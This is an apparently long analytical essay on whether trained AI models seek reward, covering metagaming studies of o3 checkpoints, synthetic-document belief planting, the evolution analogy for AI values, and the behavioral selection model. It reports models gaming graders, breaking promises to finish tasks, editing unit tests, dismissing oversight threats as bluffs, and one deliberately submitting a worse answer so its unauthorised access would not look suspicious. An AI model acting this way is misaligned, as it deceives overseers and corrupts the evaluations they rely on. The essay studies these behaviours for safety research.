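Metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task. The large improvement on the log task could mean that o3 learned to be honest for the right reasons or learned to stop writing about its graders, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. Written metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

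*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a LessWrong post, describes a simpler test in which the prompt contains a hint that an odd number will score well, but the hint conflicts with the model's instructions. Across many wordings, the late o3 checkpoint (a copy of the model saved near the end of the abilities training) followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3 did. It sometimes did so even when the prompt stated that humans would review its reasoning if it used the hint. In some of these cases, it reasoned its way to the conclusion that the threat was a bluff.

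Newer models show similar signs. Højmark and colleagues collect several from Anthropic's *system cards*, the reports it publishes with new models. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored its output accordingly. Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

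Some of the evidence comes from models' internal activity rather than from what they write. A monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic pushed the network's activity away from its internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it to earn reward.

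METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. The model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about a task's hidden tests.

Chains of thought remain hard to interpret. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical reply to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, says that metagaming "supposedly" occurred in their transcripts. The reasoning is often long and changes direction many times, so a remark about a grader may not have affected what the model finally did. Models can also act on beliefs they never write down.

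### Changing what a model believes

Højmark and colleagues therefore ask whether the model would have acted differently if it had believed that its grader wanted something else. To find out, they use *synthetic document finetuning*. Another language model writes thousands of memos, articles, transcripts and textbook pages that take some false claim for granted, and the researchers train the model under study to predict this text, much as in pretraining. The model comes to treat the claim as true. The documents describe only what graders or other people prefer and never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model can't imitate behavior it has read about.

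Planting only a belief about the grader did not show whether a model was trying to please it. Suppose a model reads that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python code, and then uses more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users must like them too. A model in early trials made a similar inference. It had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, and after reading that EU law favoured comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and started writing comprehensions.

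Højmark and colleagues dealt with this by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the other copy reads the reverse. The *contrastive gap* is

R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. If the copies use them in 80% and 30% of programs, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and a model that ignored both would have a gap of zero, however fond of comprehensions it was.

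The researchers usually report this gap in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A rise of four percentage points from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by more than five, while the same rise from 50% to 54% multiplies them by less than 1.2. Log-odds therefore allow a fairer comparison between a habit that was initially rare and one that was common.

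Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents, with nearly the same total length. Besides comprehensions, the documents covered single or double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. None of these choices affects how well a program does its task. The conflicts pitted the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional EU law. The law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it.

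### Does the method find what is there?

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released for others to download and modify. One was trained to please the grader, another to please users and the third to please OpenAI's leadership. They then checked whether the contrastive gap identified the right authority in each case.

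The method always worked on short Python tasks. For example, when users preferred the opposite style to the grader, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader's style by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method worked for the versions that pleased the grader and the leadership, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader when the grader and users disagreed.

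The researchers attribute this to imperfect training rather than to the measurement. The original model already favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well, though training had moved its gaps toward users, as intended. This explanation is plausible, but it means a positive gap alone doesn't prove that a model mainly serves its grader. Comparisons between versions of a model are more trustworthy, because any bias in the documents should affect both versions. The test models' preferences may also be easier to detect than those of ordinary models, since a small amount of training on examples probably made them fairly shallow.

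### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the same stretch of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three choices of style and two directions. They ran these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets placed the coding inside a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but only the style of the code counted toward the gap.

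Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or EU law. The estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000 in each case. If o3 had simply become more responsive to anything it read about anyone's preferences, the gaps between the other authorities should have grown too. Those gaps changed comparatively little, although the one between users and EU law probably grew somewhat (estimated probability 0.98).

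The trend was clear on the short Python tasks, where the probability that the gap grew was 1.000 against every rival, but much less clear on some others. On programming exercises in a more realistic setting, the probability was between 0.60 and 0.81. On coding tasks combined with an ethical dilemma, it was 1.000 when the grader's rival was EU law but only 0.17 when the rival was users, so the gap with users probably shrank. The researchers don't know why.

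A growing gap could also mean that later checkpoints were better at using what they had read. On the ten moral-conflict tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned the planted preferences in about 11% of its longest chains of thought, against about 1% for the early checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only samples in which the model had recalled the preferences correctly, and the average gap still grew. But this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on each of the ten tasks, so the comparison relies on little data from that checkpoint.

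The researchers could rule out some other explanations more firmly. The increase remained when they compared chains of thought of similar length, and when they measured the gap in percentages instead of log-odds. They haven't yet tested whether o3 simply associates code more closely with graders than with users or executives. They suggest testing this by pitting the grader against the official Python style guide. The trend also comes from one training run of one model, so other runs may differ.

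### The broken promise

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice that matters morally. An agent has to finish a coding task but lacks access to the editing tool it needs. A supervisor will grant access only if the agent promises never to use the tool. The agent can then keep its promise and leave the task unfinished, or break its promise and finish the task.

One copy of each checkpoint read that the grader rewards finishing tasks no matter what, but that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy read that the grader rewards honesty, but that the leadership wants the task finished. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke its promise.

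| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were about 68 times as high when it believed that the grader wanted the task done, while the early checkpoint's were about twice as high. If the late checkpoint had mainly followed the leadership, it would have broken its promise more often under the opposite belief.

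The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting point, probably because they all discussed honesty and broken commitments at length. This can't explain the gap between the two late copies, since both had read a great deal about honesty.

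In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then considers how a grader would score the run, decides that the grader's response usually depends on whether the tests pass, makes the promise and breaks it. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this way. But the same copies behaved similarly in a second scenario, where the agent could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

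These scenarios closely resemble the ones in the documents, so the planted beliefs may have been unusually easy to recall. The effect could be weaker in a long, unfamiliar task. Højmark and colleagues also note that finetuning creates a new model, and that they did not broadly check whether the documents had changed anything besides the intended beliefs.

### Models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train two models on coding tasks graded by unit tests. Both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues had no part in this training, so the two models were a useful check on their method.

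They compared each model with its original version on the short Python tasks, using the choice between comprehensions and loops. For gpt-oss-120b, learning to cheat raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. This matched the impression of Redwood's researchers that gpt-oss-120b took to reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

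The larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something more general about satisfying graders than how to edit test files. A model could learn to edit test files as a narrow trick, without caring what graders want in general, but that trick would not lead it to choose comprehensions because a grader likes them. The documents also never mentioned the cheating. The effect was less consistent elsewhere: on the broken-promise task, Kimi K2.5's gaps in coding style were small or negative, and the estimates were very uncertain.

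### Signals that did not rise

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is a much easier way to change what a model believes about its grader. Højmark and colleagues tried this too, and the results did not show reward-seeking growing over o3's training. Both checkpoints favored the grader, but the early checkpoint did so more strongly when the preferences appeared in the more authoritative parts of the prompt. When they appeared in the user's message, the late checkpoint favored the grader over users more strongly than the early one did (69 points versus 56), but favored the grader over the leadership slightly less (48 versus 50).

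Other visible signs also conflicted. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, both checkpoints wrote about satisfying a grader in roughly 30% of transcripts and acted to satisfy one in roughly 40%, but the late checkpoint searched for grading scripts more often. Of five further tests, two favoured the early checkpoint, two favoured the late one, and one was a tie.

The researchers think reward-seeking did grow, but that metagaming hid the growth. A prompt that sets a grader against a company's leadership looks like a test, and a model that notices this may choose whatever it thinks the tester wants to see. They found a clear example in GPT-5.5, a newer model. When the preferences were in the user's message, it favoured the grader by 40 points over users and by 19 points over the leadership. After they added a one-line prefix hinting that the task was a test, it leaned slightly against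 the grader in both cases.

This explains why the prompt-based results are unreliable, but it doesn't show that the document-based results are right. The researchers rejected the prompt method partly because it failed to show the increase they expected, so they can't also use that expectation to support the document method. Their validation doesn't show which method is right either, because both methods identified the right authority in models with known aims. The documents' main advantage is that the test itself contains no stated conflict for the model to notice. The researchers searched about 80,000 chains of thought for doubts about the planted beliefs and found only one response that suggested any, though more capable models may be harder to fool.

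### Wanting reward for itself or for something else

The contrastive gap measures whether beliefs about the grader change what a model does. It can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants approval in order to avoid being modified or to gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. They also include models that try to satisfy an evaluator or monitor after training.

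Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other motives a model might have, such as wanting each of its individual actions reinforced, or wanting to be deployed regardless of its reward. These motives could lead to much the same behaviour in training, but would lead to different behaviour if, for example, a low score made deployment more likely.

One commenter on the toy environment argued that the late o3 checkpoint probably wanted reward on the task at hand, because a model with a hidden long-term plan would avoid gaming that so obviously showed something was wrong. Another person replied that such a model might see little risk, since companies often release models that misbehave in this way. They added that training that rewards only ability gives a model little reason to appear well behaved. And a model that first sought reward as a means to a distant goal could develop a habit of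 seeking it, and then rarely think about the goal. The second person doubted that this checkpoint was pursuing a long-term plan, because it wasn't capable enough, but concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

In principle, we could use the same test as for money and check whether the model still wants approval once approval no longer brings anything else. We could tell it that it won't be trained any further and that its score will affect nothing. If it wanted approval only to avoid modification, it should then stop trying to please the grader. But the test only works if the model believes us, and the late o3 checkpoint tended to respond to questions about reward by reasoning at length about what the questioner really wanted.

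### Turner's conditions

Turner predicted that reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. A model can be reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense without proving him wrong, because his criteria for a reward optimizer are much stricter.

One condition is that the system chooses reward over doing the task more than 70% of the time, in diverse tasks. The 87% figure doesn't meet it, because the model expected finishing the task to earn reward. The 9% figure comes closer, because the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty did not break its promise in order to finish the task in 91% of runs. An honest model would do the same, but honesty alone can't explain why the checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs under the opposite belief. Still, one scenario and a similar follow-up are not diverse tasks, so the condition is at most partly met.

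The behaviour must also come from standard reinforcement learning, and the o3 results largely meet this condition. OpenAI was training the model for ability, and the later documents described what graders prefer without telling the model to care. The checkpoints had not yet been through safety training, so the results don't show how strongly the released o3 seeks reward.

Turner's remaining condition is that the system tries to influence the reward signal itself, which the o3 experiments don't show. The late checkpoint adapted to what it thought the grader would reward, but the researchers did not show it altering how the grader worked. The Redwood models did edit the tests that decided their reward, which Turner might call either tampering or specification gaming. Nobody has shown that, across diverse settings, those models prefer reward to finishing the task, so no single system in these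 studies is known to meet all the conditions.

His second prediction, about the cause, has not been refuted either, because none of these studies ruled out that the model was just imitating descriptions of AI in its training data.

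## How far does the human case predict what AI training will produce?

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think we can learn a great deal about AI from the human case. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. One of their main reasons is that the AI would want something other than what the companies trained it for, just as humans want something other than fitness.

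### The argument from evolution

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page in the book's online supplement, introduces the argument with squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter and mate in spring, so an urge to hide nuts spread. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes, but it would need a brain that understood winter, food and mating. Squirrels had to survive winters without such a brain, and selection produced the urge because it was much simpler. The urge is also crude, and a few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover 70% or more of the nuts they hide.

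The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Natural selection shaped humans by favouring whatever raised their inclusive fitness.
2. Humans nevertheless don't care about inclusive fitness. They care about things that used to go along with it, such as tasty food, sex and friendship.
3. Gradient descent also shapes a mind by strengthening whatever scores well, and it tends to use whichever mechanism is easiest to reach.
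4. So if developers train an AI for some goal, they should expect it to care about other things that went along with that goal in training.

The conclusion is a prediction, so it doesn't follow with certainty. How strongly the human case supports it depends on how similar natural selection and AI training are in relevant ways.

Yudkowsky and Soares see an early example in chatbots that flatter their users. Training often reinforced flattery, and they suggest that models acquired something like a basic impulse to flatter, which persists even when a user is losing touch with reality. But this example doesn't clearly support their argument. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay replying to the book, blames the training objective, since developers also trained models to make users enjoy talking to them. If so, the models learned what their developers mistakenly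 rewarded.

### Was fitness the target?

In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Kaj Sotala denies that selection optimized humans for fitness. He thinks selection favours particular traits at particular times, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them.

He illustrates this with someone who breeds moths to be light-coloured. Suppose colour depends on one gene, and the light version makes up 60% of the copies in a population of 100 moths. The breeder lets all 36 light moths breed, along with 36 of the 48 moths of middling colour and 8 of the 16 dark ones. The light version then makes up 67.5% of the copies in the next generation. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, each original copy of the light version leaves 45 copies on average, and each copy of the dark version leaves 32.5.

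Those two numbers are the fitnesses of the two versions, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing for fitness. The breeder wanted light moths, and the numbers measure how strongly the breeder favoured them. Sotala points out that the calculation is the same if birds do the choosing.

In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, and light ones returned when the air cleared. Some bacteria make a toxin along with an antidote. Once they have killed all their unprotected rivals, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that don't make it. Later the antidote becomes a waste too, and when few bacteria have it, making the toxin is an advantage again.

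Sotala concludes that we should compare what people want with the traits that selection favoured. Selection favoured caring about one's children, and most people still do. Developers can also keep rewarding the same thing throughout training, which selection didn't do. He therefore takes evolution as weak evidence that an AI trained to care about human values would still care about them as it became more capable.

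A commenter called leogao replied that the breeder and the birds differ in what causes what. The breeder chooses a colour, and that choice determines which moths are fit. In the wild, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. Blackening the trees would distinguish the two cases, because the wild population would darken while the breeder's moths stayed light.

This seems reason enough to say that natural selection pushes toward fitness, in the loose sense in which it is an optimizer at all. Sotala gives an example where even this loose claim fails. Bushes that evolve trunks spread by shading their neighbours, but once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and produce less fruit.

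Sotala still has a strong point despite this reply. Whether the human case counts as a failure depends on how broadly we describe the target. People missed the target if it was fitness, but mostly hit it if it was care for their children. Developers' goals can also be described broadly or narrowly. A model might learn the politeness and accuracy that its training directly rewarded without learning to care about its users' welfare, which was the reason for rewarding those traits.

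### Have humans done badly by evolution's measure?

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that evolution succeeded with humans. *Alignment* here means getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend, and the "sharp left turn" is Soares's term for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. Cannell thinks we should judge evolution's success by the whole species, so in his view it doesn't matter that few individuals have ever tried to spread their genes. Human brains became powerful very quickly by evolutionary standards, and the species multiplied.

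Katja Grace makes a related case in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*. A critic objected that her conclusion relies on a broad sense of "natural selection", in which surviving is what counts. That would support the prediction that AIs will be good at surviving, but not that they will do what people trained them to do.

Soares replies by looking at what people choose. In a passage quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue about Cannell's essay, he notes that our ancestors ate and had sex without knowing how either affected their fitness. When people became able to work this out, they invented condoms instead of starting to do these things for the sake of fitness. Soares also imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a device that finds safe places with plenty of food more reliably. Someone who wanted only fitness would accept, but most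 people would refuse.

*A lot of people want kids*, from the book's supplement, adds that sperm banks pay their donors, even though men who wanted descendants above all would presumably pay to donate. Most tyrants didn't use their power to have thousands of children either.

The supplement then describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, making the child immune to disease without changing its personality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would eventually want this for their children, and infer that parents don't care about their genes.

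*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) objects that this confuses a gene with a molecule. Selection spreads inherited traits, whatever carries them. If fitness depended on the number of copies of the molecule, an animal could easily raise its fitness by storing extra copies of its genome in every cell, which animals generally don't do. Parents whose children inherit their traits through some other molecule lose no fitness. I think the objection succeeds against the imagined treatment. It doesn't affect the sperm bank example, because a donor's children inherit his traits.

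The same essay suggests that a stronger desire to reproduce might have led to fewer people. Our other interests helped create industry, which made it possible to feed billions. A commenter replied that nobody could measure this, but that we can easily see that people have far more children than they would by chance and far fewer than they could.

Sotala doubts that modern contraception changed much. People limited their families long before it existed, sometimes by killing newborns or leaving them to die. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 such deaths in 141 births. Foragers also tend to have smaller families than farmers, whose children can help with the work from a young age. People have apparently always weighed children against other things. But leogao points out that the same desires now lead to fewer children than they once did, and that this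 is enough for the argument.

Most of this disagreement is about which measure to use. Soares describes what individual people want and Cannell describes how the species has fared, so both can be right. Which measure suits AI depends partly on how power is distributed. If many AIs each care a little about people, their other aims might largely cancel out. Cannell concedes that his comparison does not hold if a single AI suddenly takes over. He likens that to one medieval person gaining magical control of the world, and puts the probability at 50% to 90% that humans would still be doing reasonably well by evolution's measure afterwards.

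Steve Byrnes raises another problem for any claim that humans have scored well. The history of life so far is what we would see if evolution were optimizing for copies of DNA, but also if simulated DNA counted, or anything that works like DNA. If people someday live as software, they will have failed by the first measure and succeeded by another. Cannell answers that this hasn't happened yet, so it isn't evidence. That is fair, but it also means we can infer little from our success so far about conditions very unlike those of the past.

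### Learning within a lifetime

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution is the wrong process to compare with AI training. Evolution shaped minds only indirectly, through a genome that sets up a brain with certain learning rules and reward circuits. The brain then learns from its own experience. Pope points out that the animals in one generation take many billions of learning steps between them, but that learning is lost when they die, and only small changes in the genome carry over. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, and the network keeps what it has learned.

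Pope slightly overstates the loss, since some animals, such as young songbirds, learn from their elders. But this doesn't affect his main point that selection had no way to adjust the connections in a particular brain.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes makes a similar comparison with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. He compares the human genome to the code that programmers write to train and run the player, learning within a lifetime to the training, and an adult human to the trained player.

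This comparison changes how to read one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, that people love ice cream even though it did not exist when their tastes evolved. Pope answers in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that selection could not penalize a liking for ice cream before there was any, whereas developers can penalize a model whenever they see it doing something they don't want. The liking is also unsurprising from the point of view of a single lifetime, because people eat ice cream, it triggers a reward, and they come to want more.

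Byrnes agrees that a human lifetime is the better comparison, but doesn't find it very reassuring. He imagines a designer called Ev who created humans on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high inclusive fitness. Ev gave them a powerful learning algorithm and some inborn rewards. She made injuries painful and sugar pleasant, and added an urge to explore. After testing and adjusting the design, she left people alone.

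Today some of those people stay indoors and explore imaginary landscapes in video games. Others avoid walking under ladders, or take drugs to suppress the hunger that Ev gave them. Each of her decisions was sensible, and she fully understood the learning algorithm, but she could hardly have predicted any of this. Byrnes expects the designers of advanced AI to be similarly surprised, especially if their systems can invent new technology.

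The thought experiment is an argument against the view that choosing the rewards is enough to determine what a learner will value, but it depends on Ev's absence. If she had checked on people every year and adjusted their rewards, she might have kept them much closer to her plan. Byrnes leaves her out because he expects people will eventually let some AIs act for long periods without approving each step.

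In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Jacob Buckman defends the comparison with evolution. He likens gradient descent to human evolution, and a model's learning from its prompt to human learning. A language model can learn the rules of an invented game from its prompt without its parameters changing, much as a child's genome stays the same when the child learns a game.

If Buckman is right, Pope's objection is much weaker. But a pretrained language model already knows a great deal about the world before anyone prompts it, which makes it more like an adult than a newborn in that respect. Gradient descent evidently does some of what evolution does for us and some of what experience does, so we have to compare the processes one feature at a time.

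### Comparing the two processes

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and takes two bits, so the whole genome fits into about 750 megabytes, as *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* explains in the book's supplement. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much space.

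Selection also adds information to the genome slowly. If animals reproduce asexually and one newborn in eight survives to breed, selection can add at most three bits per generation, because picking one of eight takes three yes-or-no choices. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter after each batch of text. The difference is smaller in reinforcement learning, where a grader that only passes or fails a program supplies at most one bit per attempt, however many parameters the update changes.

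Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent's fine control could make it worse than natural selection at producing traits like honesty. Our ancestors did better when others thought they were good friends. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, so a simple way to make people look like good friends was to make them actually care about their friends. A large network has room for a vast number of rules about what to say and when, so gradient descent depends less on this shortcut.

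*Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement, makes a similar argument about sympathy. People probably imagine what others feel with the same parts of the brain they use for their own feelings, which may be why they wince when they see someone in pain. A network doesn't start out with a humanlike brain to reuse in this way.

These arguments are plausible, but they depend on guesses about which solutions gradient descent finds easiest. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it has some bias toward simple solutions, though a weaker one than natural selection has. Researchers can study this bias directly in neural networks instead of relying on the analogy with evolution.

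A clearer difference is that a language model can represent the ideas we want it to value before reinforcement learning begins. Biologists had no concept of inclusive fitness until 1964, so none of our ancestors could have wanted it under that description. A language model is first trained on text about kindness, honesty and human welfare, and *Selective breeding as a better analogy* notes that current models can explain such ideas well. Reinforcement learning could therefore at least produce a motive directed at an idea the model already has.

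But missing concepts can't be the whole explanation for what humans want. Our ancestors understood what a grandchild was, and the number of surviving grandchildren is a much better guide to fitness than the taste of sugar. Selection still didn't make grandchildren most people's main aim. Either such a motive was hard to build from genes, or people who planned everything around grandchildren would have done worse. A network may not face the first obstacle, but it could face the second if always reasoning about human welfare made it slower or more prone to mistakes than following simple habits.

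Developers can also test a model, find that it flatters people, change the training and test it again. Nobody did this for humans, and selection can't correct a mistake until it affects reproduction. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* makes this point and adds that selection is slower. Selection typically needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable change in a mammal, which the essay estimates is 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as AI training takes.

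Inspection helps only with faults that developers can detect. For example, safety training may have made o3 more honest about its logs, or it may only have stopped o3 from writing about its graders. Developers who reward a model for passing their tests may therefore hide a problem instead of fixing it.

This matters most if conditions later change a lot. Humans invented farming, cities and contraception faster than selection could respond. Developers can retrain a model when its circumstances change, so in ordinary use they should keep up much better than selection did. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system that can invent its own technology and that people can no longer correct. They expect that if it cared about friendliness roughly as we care about fitness, it would find substitutes for friendliness, as we found contraception. Some critics reject this prediction because they expect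 developers to stay in control, and others because they think the system's values would hold up even if developers lost control. Evidence for one of these views isn't evidence for the other.

The last difference is that language models learn by imitating people. Natural selection had no examples of the creature it would produce. Pretraining gives a model billions of examples of people keeping promises, comforting friends and explaining why they did so, along with many examples of people lying.

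Yudkowsky and Soares reply that someone can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk. A model could likewise predict what a kind person will say without being kind. This is a good reason not to infer kindness from kind words, but it doesn't show that imitation has no effect on a model's motives. If developers start from a network that can already produce what a helpful person would write, training it to be helpful may strengthen that pattern more readily than it creates some alien motive that leads to the same words. Whether it does again depends on how gradient descent works, which we can't determine from the history of our species.

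### Selective breeding

Animal breeding lies between natural selection and AI training. It relies on the same mutation and inheritance as natural selection, which have no goals, but breeders choose which animals reproduce based on the traits they want. AI developers are in a similar position when they choose the training text and rewards.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy* uses dogs as its main example. Over some ten thousand years alongside people, dogs have developed smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Dogs of many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of those that do belong to breeds that people selected for aggression. Dogs, like humans, do not maximize their inclusive fitness, but in the homes and fields where they live, they behave much as their breeders wanted.

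The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested a similar test with people. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have these traits across the range of things people do today. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully kept the breeding programme going, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, replied to this argument in a personal capacity. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see, because deer can't easily tell orange from green, but a side effect is that tigers look bright orange to us. The staff member expects AI training to have similar side effects, because it shapes only the behaviour that developers think to check. Breeders started with a familiar animal and still produced pugs, whose flat faces make it hard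 for them to breathe, and AI developers start with something much stranger.

A critic answered that traits nobody checks don't vary at random, because networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their training data. A model is therefore unlikely to have an elaborate hidden aim merely because no test ruled it out. This reduces the number of possible surprises, but the simpler rule can still be the wrong one, as "go right" is when the intended rule is "get the coin".

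The comparison with breeding also weakens one common reason for expecting an AI to seek power. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, notes that we naturally expect intelligent aliens to want dominance because they too may have evolved by natural selection. A breeder can select against dominance, and developers can likewise choose not to reward it. They might still reward it by accident if controlling other people's resources helped a model finish its tasks.

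AI developers have some advantages over breeders and parents. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, and a dog's genome has no room for an idea as complicated as what people would want from an ideal companion. Parents can't choose what their children's brains find rewarding, and some children enjoy bullying. Developers can choose what to reward, and gradient descent lets them adjust the whole network in detail.

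Even so, the essay doesn't treat dogs as proof that superintelligent AI would be safe. It imagines dogs that became far more intelligent than people and replaced us with owners who loved them more and played with them longer. These dogs would still have the affection that breeders gave them. But breeders selected for affection in animals that depended on people, and never had a chance to see what it would lead to without that dependence.

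### How much can one case show?

After the exchange with leogao, Sotala distinguished two versions of the argument from evolution, accepting the weaker and rejecting the stronger. The weaker version is that a motive, once it exists, keeps operating whether or not it still has the effects that made it spread. We therefore have no particular reason to expect a trained goal to lead to the intended results in very different conditions. The stronger version is that the human case gives good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart so far from the goal that we would hardly recognize it.

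leogao thinks the weaker version is enough to justify serious worry. Some human motives, such as curiosity and the fear of death, leave nearly everything about how to satisfy them to the person's own reasoning. They can lead to entirely new behaviour when circumstances change. For most of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease, and then people wiped out smallpox. Sotala replies that our ancestors would have understood the motive immediately and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. If an AI's motives extended to new situations in that way, he thinks, we would generally be happy with the results.

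As Turner argued, the human case does refute the claim that selecting for something must produce an agent that wants it. This holds even if natural selection isn't very similar to AI training, and the agent that ran past the coin is a closer counterexample.

We can learn much less from a single case about how often an optimizer's product wants something other than the target. Suppose we start by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After one case in which the two differ, our best estimate rises from 50% to 67%, but we should still give a 90% probability to the rate lying between about 22% and 97%. Even this estimate assumes that natural selection is a typical training process, which it plainly isn't.

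Direct evidence from trained models would soon outweigh the human case. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the argument to estimating a current war's casualties from the average for all wars, even though reports from that war are available. If researchers tested 100 trained models in new conditions and 20 of them pursued unintended goals, our estimate would be 20.6% without the human case and 21.4% with it.

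The estimate would apply only to models and conditions like the ones tested. Nobody can yet test a system that is far more capable than people and beyond their control, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to predict its behavior by analogy. Humans are the only product of selection we know of that learned to remake its surroundings, and we don't know how typical we are.

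## What values does a training process leave in a model?

Suppose a company trains a coding model on 100 tasks, each with one test, and gives it a point for each test it passes. Ten of the tests contain mistakes, so only a wrong program can pass them. A model that tries to do what the company intended writes 100 correct programs and earns 90 points, while a model that tries to pass the tests writes wrong programs for those ten tasks and earns 100.

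The company can't work out from the human case which of these models it will get. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to predict this from the training process. They start from the idea that a motivation gains influence in an AI to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets that motivation selected.

Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" for anything that pushes an AI toward actions the AI expects to bring about some result. The term is broader than "value" and includes a tendency to close every bracket in a program. They don't claim that anything inside the network looks like a motivation. A motivation's influence is how much the AI's actions would change without it, and in how many situations.

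### From actions to influence

The behavioural selection model is a diagram of what an AI's actions can cause. For example, a coding agent's actions affect how many tests its program passes and how highly a second AI rates the program, and these two scores add up to the reward. The reward determines how much training strengthens the motivations behind the actions, and so how much influence those motivations have in *deployment*, when the company puts the agent to use. Influence in deployment has further effects. An agent that wanted there to be many paperclips in the distant future could use its influence to get more made.

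We can predict how a motivation will fare by finding its goal on the diagram and asking whether an agent that competently pursued it would also gain influence in deployment. An agent that wants tests to pass earns reward by passing them, and one that wants paperclips also earns reward if it understands that it needs influence later.

The values that training leaves in an agent can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file where the company records rewards. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, it earns reward and training strengthens the motivation. If it can edit the log file, it can get the high number without earning reward, and training doesn't strengthen the motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris state the general rule as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for", but the correlation has to hold even when the agent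 tries to exploit it.

### Motivations that earn full reward

On this diagram, three quite different kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward.

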